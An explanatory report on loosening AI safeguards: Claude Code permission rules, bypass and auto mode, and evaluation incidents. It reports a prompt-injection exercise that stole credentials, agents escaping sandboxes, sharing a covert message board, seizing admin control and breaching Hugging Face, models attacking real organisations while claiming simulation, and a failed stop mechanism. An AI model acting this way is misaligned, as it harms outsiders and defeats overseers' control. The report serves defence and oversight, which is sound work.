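ChatGPT's release is evidence for both sides. Its users found faults and uses that OpenAI had not predicted, but nothing in the preview limited how many people a fault could reach. Mythos Preview is the best example of containment, because it gave defenders a head start during which the public couldn't use the model's full abilities. Nobody knows whether the restriction prevented any attacks, because nobody can observe what would have followed an open release.

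### Decisions to make before launch

The maker should first decide which harm each limit is meant to contain, because the evidence for lifting the limit has to be about that harm. User enthusiasm is a good reason to keep developing a product, but it doesn't show that the product is safe for more people.

| Limit | What it contains | Evidence for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | The harm a rare fault does before anyone repairs it | Faults per 1,000 sessions, and the time from report to repair |
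| Choice of users | Misuse by strangers, or mistakes by less skilled people | Outside attacks on the safeguards the public will get; trials with ordinary users |
| What the model may do | Damage from a single mistake | Enough clean runs to support the failure rate the maker needs |
| No production use | Losses for the customers' own customers | Records of outages and errors, and a tested way to return to the old system |

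Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which gives selected organisations access to Gemini for cybersecurity work, is an example of how to set a specific limit on users. Its terms admit only an organisation's internal security, incident response and penetration testing teams, whereas a limit of "trusted partners" would let each partner decide whom to trust. Each person must log in individually, and the organisation must track how its employees use the model, so misuse can be traced to the person responsible.

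A company should lift a preview's limits one at a time, a few weeks apart. If it opens the preview to the public and gives the model new tools on the same day, and faults then double, it can't easily tell which change caused the increase. The same applies to agents, where the preview may be a permission setting such as auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The maker should also decide what happens if demand exceeds the plan. If it caps the preview at 1,000 users, anyone else who applies goes on a waiting list. A popular preview with no cap can become a mass-market product in a week, and the maker then has to choose between disappointing millions of people and accepting a risk that nobody assessed. Raising the cap is reasonable if the person who set it first reviews the fault record and signs off on the new number.

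The deadline for safety documents should depend on who can use the product, whether the maker calls it experimental or finished. The maker can commit to publishing a system card by the day sign-up opens to everyone. If a test is still running, the card can list it as unfinished and say when the results are due. Readers will then know what the maker has not yet checked, and the maker has a reason to delay opening sign-up if the list looks too long.

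The maker needs to decide on the contract separately. Once it allows production use, preview terms are hard to justify for long, and a maker that isn't ready to offer normal terms may not be ready to allow production use either. If it still wants to allow production use under preview terms, it can set a date, say six months ahead, when it will either offer normal terms or stop accepting new production customers. Customers who already depend on the product would need longer notice, because ending a preview suddenly can do as much damage as a fault in the product.

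## Loosening an AI agent's permissions

The maker of a preview decides how widely to open it, but an AI agent's users can also loosen its permissions, often with a single keystroke in the middle of other work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-documented case because Anthropic has published figures on how users loosened its controls and has since changed the default.

### Prompts, rules, sandboxes and modes

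Claude Code works on the user's computer, where it can read files, change them and run commands. At launch it could read freely but had to ask for permission, through an approval prompt, before changing a file, running a command or using the network.

A standing rule sets in advance how an action is handled. An allow rule lets the action through, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule always brings up the prompt. According to *Stop asking me* (2026), a guide to these settings, deny takes priority over ask, and ask over allow.

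A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, so safety depends less on anyone's attention. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks the network unless the user opens it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. A user can still approve a command that runs outside the sandbox, so a careless click can undo the protection.

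A mode sets the default permissions for a whole session. In bypass mode, which users can start with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, Claude Code runs commands without asking. Anthropic says deny rules still block actions in this mode, so they are the safest way to prohibit anything an agent must never do.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why prompts and rules need a sandbox as a backup. A researcher emailed an employee instructions to paste into Claude Code, including a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking whether the user had asked for the action would not have caught the theft, because the user had pasted in the request. Blocking the network connection would still have stopped it.

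### How one click becomes a standing rule

When Claude Code wants to run a project's tests, its prompt offers "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" and "No". The asterisk stands for anything that follows "npm test". According to Anthropic, choosing "don't ask again" for a command is permanent in that project folder, while for a file edit it lasts only until the session ends. A user who assumes from experience with file edits that command approvals also expire will be wrong.

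The rule can also be much broader than the command that prompted it. In *Claude Code (Part 4)*, by the blogger haddley, the user chose "don't ask again" when the agent first ran PowerShell, a program for controlling a computer through typed commands. Claude Code then allowed every command starting with PowerShell's name. Since PowerShell can delete files, change settings and start other programs, the user had approved almost anything. Claude Code saved the rule in a personal settings file that it keeps out of the shared project, so colleagues reviewing the project would not see it.

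Such a click records a scope, but no reason, end condition or expiry rule. Adding a narrower rule later doesn't restrict the permission, because Claude Code merges the lists from all its settings files. If a user's general settings allow every Python command, they are all still allowed after a project file adds a rule for only one Python script. The user has to delete the broad rule or add a deny rule. The `/permissions` command lists every rule and the file it comes from.

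Many users have loosened their settings in this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives these figures:

- 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.
- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
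- 5% allowed any command at all, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that amount to nearly the same thing.

If the last two figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The 62% is less alarming than it looks because it includes people who once allowed a harmless test command. The share of sessions in bypass mode is more serious because those sessions had no approval step from the start.

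### From preview to default

Within weeks of Claude Code's launch, users showed approval fatigue, paying less attention to each permission prompt as the prompts accumulated. They approved about 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a language-model classifier makes the decision instead of the user.

Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without the classifier. For most other actions, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass re-examines whatever the first one flagged. After a block, the agent has to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking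 the user for approval.

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026, at first only on its Team plan. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that the mode might still allow some risky actions. Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July. On 7 August, the company announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. By then it no longer advised using auto mode only in isolated environments, but it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

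Enterprise customers still had to opt in, as did customers using Claude through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Anthropic planned to switch them within about a month, to give their administrators time to review the change. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations.

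The switch left some old permissions in place. Users who had pinned a default mode kept it, so someone who had pinned bypass mode could keep working without any checks. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to run any code, but those rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Someone who switches back to manual approval to be more careful may therefore find that Python commands run without approval.

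### What the tests measured

Anthropic has published several tests of auto mode. The first three in the table date from an early version of the classifier.

| What the test used | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Anthropic | Classifier missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Anthropic | Classifier missed 5.7% |
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Anthropic | Classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
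| One dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid testers | A research vendor hired by Anthropic | Auto mode missed 11%; testers missed 86% |
| Artificial attacks inserted into coding sessions | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | Classifier missed 12% at first, 7% after changes |
| 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, ten tries each | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic | No attack succeeded |

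The 17% comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action, such as approval of a similar one earlier in the session. The shuttle engineers made a similar mistake when they used one approval to justify the next.

The comparison with people is the most important test because its commands were known to be dangerous. Partway through a coding session, the test replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, and auto mode blocked 937 of them. Testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so having both check every command would have stopped almost no more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands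 early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them more careless than an engineer whose own database is at stake. A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

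The result with hidden instructions supports auto mode less than it seems to, because only 0.09% of the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode. The models' own resistance accounts for almost the whole result, which leaves little room to measure what auto mode adds.

### A worn-down safeguard or a better one

On one reading, users' habits weakened the safeguard and Anthropic then changed the product to match. Users approved nearly every permission request, many turned the requests off, and Anthropic then made working without them normal. The change in how Anthropic judged auto mode supports this reading. Its early article compared auto mode with both extremes of oversight, and conceded that for someone who reviews every action carefully it was "arguably a regression". By August the company was testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user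 clicking through prompts". The standard had shifted from the prompt's intended purpose to the way people actually used it. Anthropic has also loosened its own access rules. It says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

On the other reading, the prompt was already failing and Anthropic replaced it with something that works better. The testers' early results support this, because the prompt failed to stop 83% of dangerous commands even before fatigue had built up. Comparing auto mode with a perfectly careful user would also be unrealistic if hardly any such users exist.

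The approval rate can't show which reading is right. Anthropic put it at 97% by August, but a careful reviewer would also approve 97 prompts out of 100 if 97 of the commands were harmless. The answer depends on how many dangerous commands people catch and whether the evidence came before the decision. The tester study favours replacement on the first point, but the record on the second is mixed. Anthropic published its evidence a week before it began to change the default, so that decision comes close to a confirmation. Its note on general availability in July gives only the date, and the Trajectory Labs test can't have supported that step because it used software versions from 17 July, a week after general availability. Anthropic has published no pass mark fixed in advance and hasn't said who made either decision.

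Replacement explains the new default better than erosion does, but the earlier spread of broad rules and bypass mode looks much more like erosion. The main reservation is that Anthropic ran or paid for all of these tests and sells the product they favour. Independent researchers could repeat the tester study with engineers working on their own projects. Anthropic could also publish the number of harmful actions per 1,000 sessions before and after August, counting all sessions rather than only flagged ones.

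More work can offset a lower miss rate, so it would help to know how much more the agents now do. Suppose a company's agents attempt two dangerous actions a day. At the rates in the tester study, people would let through about 1.7 and auto mode about 0.2. If the agents did eight times as much work in auto mode, with the same share of dangerous actions, about as many would get through as under human review. The increase so far seems far smaller. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more code changes.

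### Old instructions, new agents

Replacing a default doesn't remove the workarounds people wrote for the old one. Anthropic found one such workaround internally and included it in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account, describes the incident.

An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started several sub-agents to handle parts of the task. Because of instructions left over from earlier work, it started them with the option that skips permission checks. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the sub-agents. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs running on the cluster, and people noticed only because the jobs were gone.

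Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this without a monitoring record. Lemieux and Abouzeid report low confidence in this explanation.

The instructions partly fit the definition of hardening. Somebody once had a use for skipping the checks, and the permission carried over to new agents without any sign of a fresh decision. But nobody can tell from the public accounts who wrote the instructions, when, or whether they were meant to be temporary, so the first three of the five questions have no answer. The case does show how a bypass spreads. An instruction to start agents without checks applies to every agent that anyone later starts from it, while clicking "don't ask again" loosens permissions for only one project.

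Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reported that the company was building further controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review on the blog thezvi, quotes the company's admission that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of the most sensitive clusters.

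Auto mode deals with part of this problem by checking a task when an agent hands it to a sub-agent. At that point, the check can still compare the task with what the person asked for. Inside the sub-agent, the main agent's instruction looks like a user's request, so everything seems authorised.

### Access that ends with the task

Permission rules control what an agent may try, and its credentials (the keys and passwords it uses to log in to other systems) determine what it can do in those systems. A temporary credential expires automatically, but a standing one works until somebody cancels it.

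Suppose an agent needs a database for three tasks a day, each lasting 20 minutes. A standing key gives it access 24 hours a day, though it needs only one, and a thief who copies the key can use it at any hour and still use it next month. If the system instead issues a new key for each task, and each key expires after 30 minutes, a stolen key stops working within half an hour. Expiry doesn't protect the database from the agent's own mistakes during a task, so the key must also limit what the agent can do, for example by letting it read one table and change nothing.

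Microsoft does both in Azure SRE Agent, which helps keep cloud services running and has access to live systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), two of its engineers describe giving the agent only the access it needs, through short-lived credentials, and requiring a person's approval before it changes anything. After a year in live use, they concluded that these measures were only part of the solution, because a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system one click at a time. They therefore moved more of the controls into the software around the agent, where the agent can't alter them, and consider human review appropriate for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

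OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers Auto-review as an alternative to Full Access. In the Trajectory Labs test, hidden instructions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19% of attempts with Full Access and in 5.8% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so its current rate may differ.

Anthropic uses temporary credentials in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Each session gets its own token with reduced rights, which the company can cancel without affecting the user's login. Cowork could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own, and outsiders reported an attack that exploited this. Instructions in a malicious file made Claude upload the user's documents to Anthropic's address with the attacker's key, so the documents went to the attacker's account. The attack worked because approving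 an address in effect approved everything that anyone could do there. Anthropic fixed this by letting through only requests that carry the session's own token.

For its internal systems, Anthropic has also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights (the files that make up a trained model) or customer data.

### A procedure for loosening permissions

A team can let an agent work with fewer interruptions without giving it permanent freedom.

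1. **Block the worst actions first.** The team writes deny rules for things the agent must never do, and sets up a sandbox without network access. Later permissions then have less to put at risk.
2. **Grant access for one task.** For a bug fix, the agent might get permission to run the project's tests and edit two folders until a colleague accepts the change. Claude Code won't end a saved command rule on that day, so the team has to delete it. Starting each task in a fresh copy of the project also helps, because the personal settings file stays behind, but rules in a user's general settings still apply.
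3. **Remove rules that nobody uses.** The team can delete any allow rule that the agent hasn't needed in the past 30 days, since deleting one too many costs only a single extra prompt. Broad rules should go even if the agent uses them daily, once narrower ones have replaced them.
4. **Check what new agents inherit.** Someone should search scripts and saved instructions for options that skip permission checks, and block those options centrally wherever sensitive systems are involved. A sub-agent should get no more access than its part of the job requires.
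5. **Measure the approvals.** The useful figures are the share of prompts that people approve, broken down by type of action, and the time they take to answer.

If people approve more than about 95% of one type of prompt, the team should assume that the prompt no longer works as a check until a test shows otherwise. The cutoff is a judgement. To test the prompt, the team can occasionally replace its text with a dangerous command that won't run, as in Anthropic's study. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when. With 20 such prompts, a group that normally catches half of dangerous commands would catch five or fewer only about 2% of the time, so a result that low means the prompt isn't protecting much.

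Telling people to read permission prompts more carefully is unlikely to help for long. The team can instead run the agent in a sandbox, which makes most prompts unnecessary, or let a classifier handle routine commands. It can also ask people to review whole plans rather than single actions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about quality rather than safety, but they show that people still read requests that require a real decision.

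## Switching safeguards off for an evaluation

Testers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do without them, whereas users who loosen an agent's permissions usually want fewer interruptions. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations, and all three bodies published accounts of what went wrong.

### Why testers remove a classifier

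A developer testing a model's hacking ability wants to know the worst the model could do, but a classifier that blocks dangerous requests hides this. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and the classifier blocks 95% of the successful attempts. The test then shows three solved tasks, and the developer may conclude that the model needs little protection. But anyone who later gets around the classifier or steals the model's files can use the model to solve all 60.

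*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that developers' safety policies commonly state an intention to test models without underestimating their capabilities. Leaving safety classifiers on may prevent a hacking test from running. OpenAI found that its production safeguards would have flagged its models' work on one such test as unsafe, because the test requires the behaviour that the safeguards are meant to stop.

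This reason covers only the protections that would change the score.

| Safeguard | Does it hide the model's ability? | During the test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that blocks dangerous requests | Yes | Off |
| The model's trained refusals | Partly | Depends on the question the test asks |
| Network isolation | Only if the task needs the internet | On, with any exception limited to named addresses |
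| Stated limits on what the agent may attack | No | On |
| Monitor for actions outside the task | No | On |
| Power to stop the run | No | On |

Isolation is the difficult case because a human attacker has the internet, and a sealed test may underestimate what a model could do with it. Testers can partly make up for this by copying the necessary tools and documents into the sealed environment beforehand, though that takes more work than opening a connection.

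### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared service inside OpenAI's research network. OpenAI had turned off its production classifiers. The models were also less likely to refuse requests (OpenAI, 2026).

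The first signs had come two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the shared service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. On 26 May agents used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and saw some of the internet access. The leaders who had to respond to trouble in July still didn't know about the board.

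On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before, and they kept it until their heavy use caused an outage on 4 July.

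The outage led to a fuller investigation. On 5 July responders discovered the takeover, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They then blocked the flaw they had found and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new board.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Lemieux and Abouzeid estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before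 Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July it connected them with the break-in and blocked ExploitGym from running.

After the advice of 27 June, the run continued because nobody had established a need to stop it, although staff already knew that agents were moving through the network in a way nobody had intended. Before the restart of 7 July, responders stopped the run and closed the route the agents had used, but they did not address the behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood even the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue. Closing a hole is the right response to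 a security issue, but it does much less when hundreds of agents still have the same reason to look for another.

That reason lay partly in the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around a broken task by unintended means. The restart on 7 July used the same model and the same unsolved tasks, so it recreated the conditions that had produced the first takeover. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart or what they knew.

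### What the missing protections would have done

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company had not extended the protections on its released products to all internal evaluations. The company then tested what effect some of those protections would have had.

Running the models with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. An evaluation with many runs could still produce several attacks. Suppose one run in ten attacked infrastructure without the production setup. A 100-fold reduction would make that one in a thousand, so ten attempts at each of the 898 tasks would produce about nine attacks. The 100-fold figure measures attacks, not test scores, so it doesn't show whether the production setup would have made the models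 look less capable than they are.

OpenAI's monitor, which reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, did not run on these evaluations, although it covered many training runs and most of the staff's coding agents. In a later test, the version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That test may have been easier than a real first encounter, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitoring behind its investigation. An earlier alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the run continued after OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

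### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models, but the internet connection was a mistake, caused by a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environments. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the answer.

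In one case Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had noticed the intrusions.

The first search also missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found nothing else as severe.

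Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. The July search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of containing any of them. Sampling can show how often a common problem occurs, but it is likely to miss a rare problem even when that problem is serious.

In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that everything it saw was part of a simulation. But by September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards believing this. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated rerun, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action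 about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's tests of its monitors also complicate OpenAI's result. New live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A tester who relies on a model's written reasoning therefore needs a second check that doesn't depend on it, such as an alarm for any connection to an outside address.

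### The UK institute's open connection

AISI chose to give its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and it wanted to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It also disabled the developers' classifiers, as its role as a trusted tester allows. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

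The behaviour began on 25 July, but the alert didn't come until 28 July. AISI ended every run within an hour of it. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation. Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions, and found the result "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were also off.

AISI said it had accepted the risk of an open connection when models were weaker, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have limited this one too.

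### Exemptions, mistakes and omissions

| Tester | Off or open on purpose | Open or wrong by mistake | Never in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Production classifiers | No opening left by mistake; agents exploited unknown software flaws | Reasoning monitor on these evaluations |
| Anthropic | Production classifiers | Internet connection | Live monitoring of most evaluations |
| AISI | Developers' classifiers; limits on internet access | Instructions for some tasks | Monitor built for the evaluation |

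A reviewer can ask whoever approved a deliberate exemption whether the reason for it still holds. Nobody knew about Anthropic's open connection, so someone would have had to try connecting from inside the test environment to find it. To find safeguards the evaluation never had, a tester can list the ones on the released product and ask why any are missing from the evaluation.

Anthropic reported further problems on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune and The Business Times reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay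 in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Although Anthropic considered the impact minimal, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This went further than its August rule, which made a sealed environment the default but allowed exceptions. A suspension is also provisional, and whoever lifts it will need evidence that the models now stop when they meet a restriction.

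### What the testers changed

In August OpenAI made reasoning monitors compulsory for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also began to set clearer rules on who must respond to an incident, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI introduced a rule that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued without anyone having to show that it was safe. The system is meant to page responders within 30 minutes of finding the activity, so agents could keep working for about an hour after it finds them. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to broad control of several groups of servers. Pausing them within an hour would have been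 soon enough then, but it may not be for a faster model. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

Anthropic deployed a classifier that monitors the company's own evaluations for escape attempts, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now verify the isolation before every evaluation, state the permitted targets and monitor each run in real time. Anthropic also advises them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, because a false claim had contributed to Claude treating real systems as simulated.

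AISI will now require a justification for internet access, which it used to grant by default. It is also adding live monitoring and a check that each task can be solved within the rules.

### Whether the changes have lasted

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment and the mechanism for stopping it did not work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training again. The escape happened in training, not in an evaluation, but it exposed a weakness in the August reforms, because clear authority to stop a run is useless if the stop command fails.

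OpenAI responded with further controls. On 28 September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. In October it set up offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. OpenAI then resumed its largest training work with stronger defences. Unlike the restart in July, this one followed a deliberate attempt to break the repaired system.

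OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests of the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic. By 18 November, the company was monitoring every internal use that involved tools, a broader requirement than in August, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI also addressed the failed stop in its announcement that day. Research jobs now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

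This is encouraging, but it covers less than four months and comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Better evidence would be the number of severe alerts, how long each pause took, and who approved each restart and why. METR has an agreement to investigate the four Anthropic incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. The October disclosures don't show that Anthropic's August reforms failed, at least in the police case, because Claude sent that tip in July.

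### Hardening or a gap in the design

Turning off the classifiers doesn't fit the definition of hardening, because the reason for turning them off still applies. Testers need to measure what a model can do, and that need grows as models improve.

OpenAI's missing monitor doesn't fit the pattern of a temporary exemption becoming permanent either. The company had built its monitoring mainly for staff use of coding agents and had never extended it to these evaluations, so nobody seems to have removed it temporarily and forgotten to restore it. An end date would not have closed this gap in the design. Anthropic's open connection was an error from the start.

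AISI's internet access comes closest to a temporary exemption becoming permanent. The decision to allow it was based on what earlier models could do, and AISI admits that the connection stayed open after those abilities had changed. AISI doesn't say whether anyone originally meant the arrangement to be temporary. But if the permission had expired with each new generation of models, AISI would have had to reconsider it before it was too late.

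The same may be true of the wider practice. AISI notes that open internet access and disabled classifiers had been common in evaluations, and Anthropic observes that a test range can look low-risk because all its targets are fictional. Both were easier to defend when a model that acted outside its task could do little damage. This inference rests on too few accounts to establish the normalization of deviance.

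Lemieux and Abouzeid include "safeguard parity" among their remedies, which implies that a model under test should have safeguards like those on a released model. Full parity would bring back the classifier and spoil the measurement. A more workable rule is to require parity by default and have the tester give a written reason for each safeguard left out.

### A checklist for starting, pausing and restarting

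Before the start:

1. Write down which safeguard has to be off and what it would hide. Leave every other safeguard on.
2. Try to reach the internet and the company's own systems from inside the test environment. Then have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without an internet connection.
3. Check that each task has a solution within the rules, and tell the agent to stop and report if it can't find one. An unsolved task can still be useful for measuring a stronger model, but somebody should know a legitimate solution.
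4. State the permitted targets and actions as instructions.
5. Set up a live monitor that knows those limits, and a separate alarm for network traffic.
6. Name the people who can stop the run and a different person who can approve a restart, with deputies for nights and weekends.
7. Send a false alert during a harmless run, order a stop, and time how long the agents take to halt.
8. End the permission on a fixed date or at any change of model, whichever comes first.

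During the run, pause if:

- an agent reaches a system outside the permitted targets, even if it does no damage
- agents that should be working separately exchange messages
- an agent gains access that nobody gave it
- responders can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false

After pausing, keep the logs, cancel the agents' credentials, search other runs for the same behaviour and warn any outsiders who may be affected.

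Before a restart:

1. Explain why the agents acted as they did as well as how they got through. If the reason is still there, change the task or the model, or keep the run paused.
2. Ask other teams whether they have seen anything similar. In July, that question might have brought the observations from late May to the people in charge.
3. Have people or models attack the repaired environment, including by routes that the agents haven't used yet.
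4. Get written approval from the person named for this, who should not need the results for a release.
5. Begin with a few runs under constant watch, and treat the earlier permission as expired.

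## Using a model inside the company before release

A developer's staff may work with an unreleased model for months, whereas an evaluation ends when the testers have their results. During internal use, the model is exempt from checks that a public release would bring, such as a published system card and, for the most capable models, outside testing. Nobody has to apply for this exemption, and it lasts until the company releases the model, so it can easily lack an owner and an end date.

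### Few users, trusted staff, easy withdrawal

A company has sensible reasons to check a model less before internal use than before release. When only a few dozen people use the model, a fault affects few people. The users are employees, so the company knows who they are and can discipline anyone who misuses it. If something goes wrong, the company can withdraw the model without letting down customers.

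These reasons suit a chatbot that answers employees' questions, but they are weaker for an agent. Suppose an unreleased model does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 hours of work. Fifty engineers who each chat with it for an hour a day use it for about 1,000 hours a month, so the expected number of harmful acts is 0.1 a month. If each engineer instead keeps ten agents running day and night, the agents work 360,000 hours a month and the expected number is 36. Some research projects use far more agents. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

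Trusting an employee also doesn't mean trusting an agent that acts with that employee's access. OpenAI's internal coding agents can reach some company systems and read the code behind its safeguards, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). A customer's agent normally can't do either. In March 2026 the monitor for these agents reviewed each session only after it ended, so it could detect a harmful action but not prevent it.

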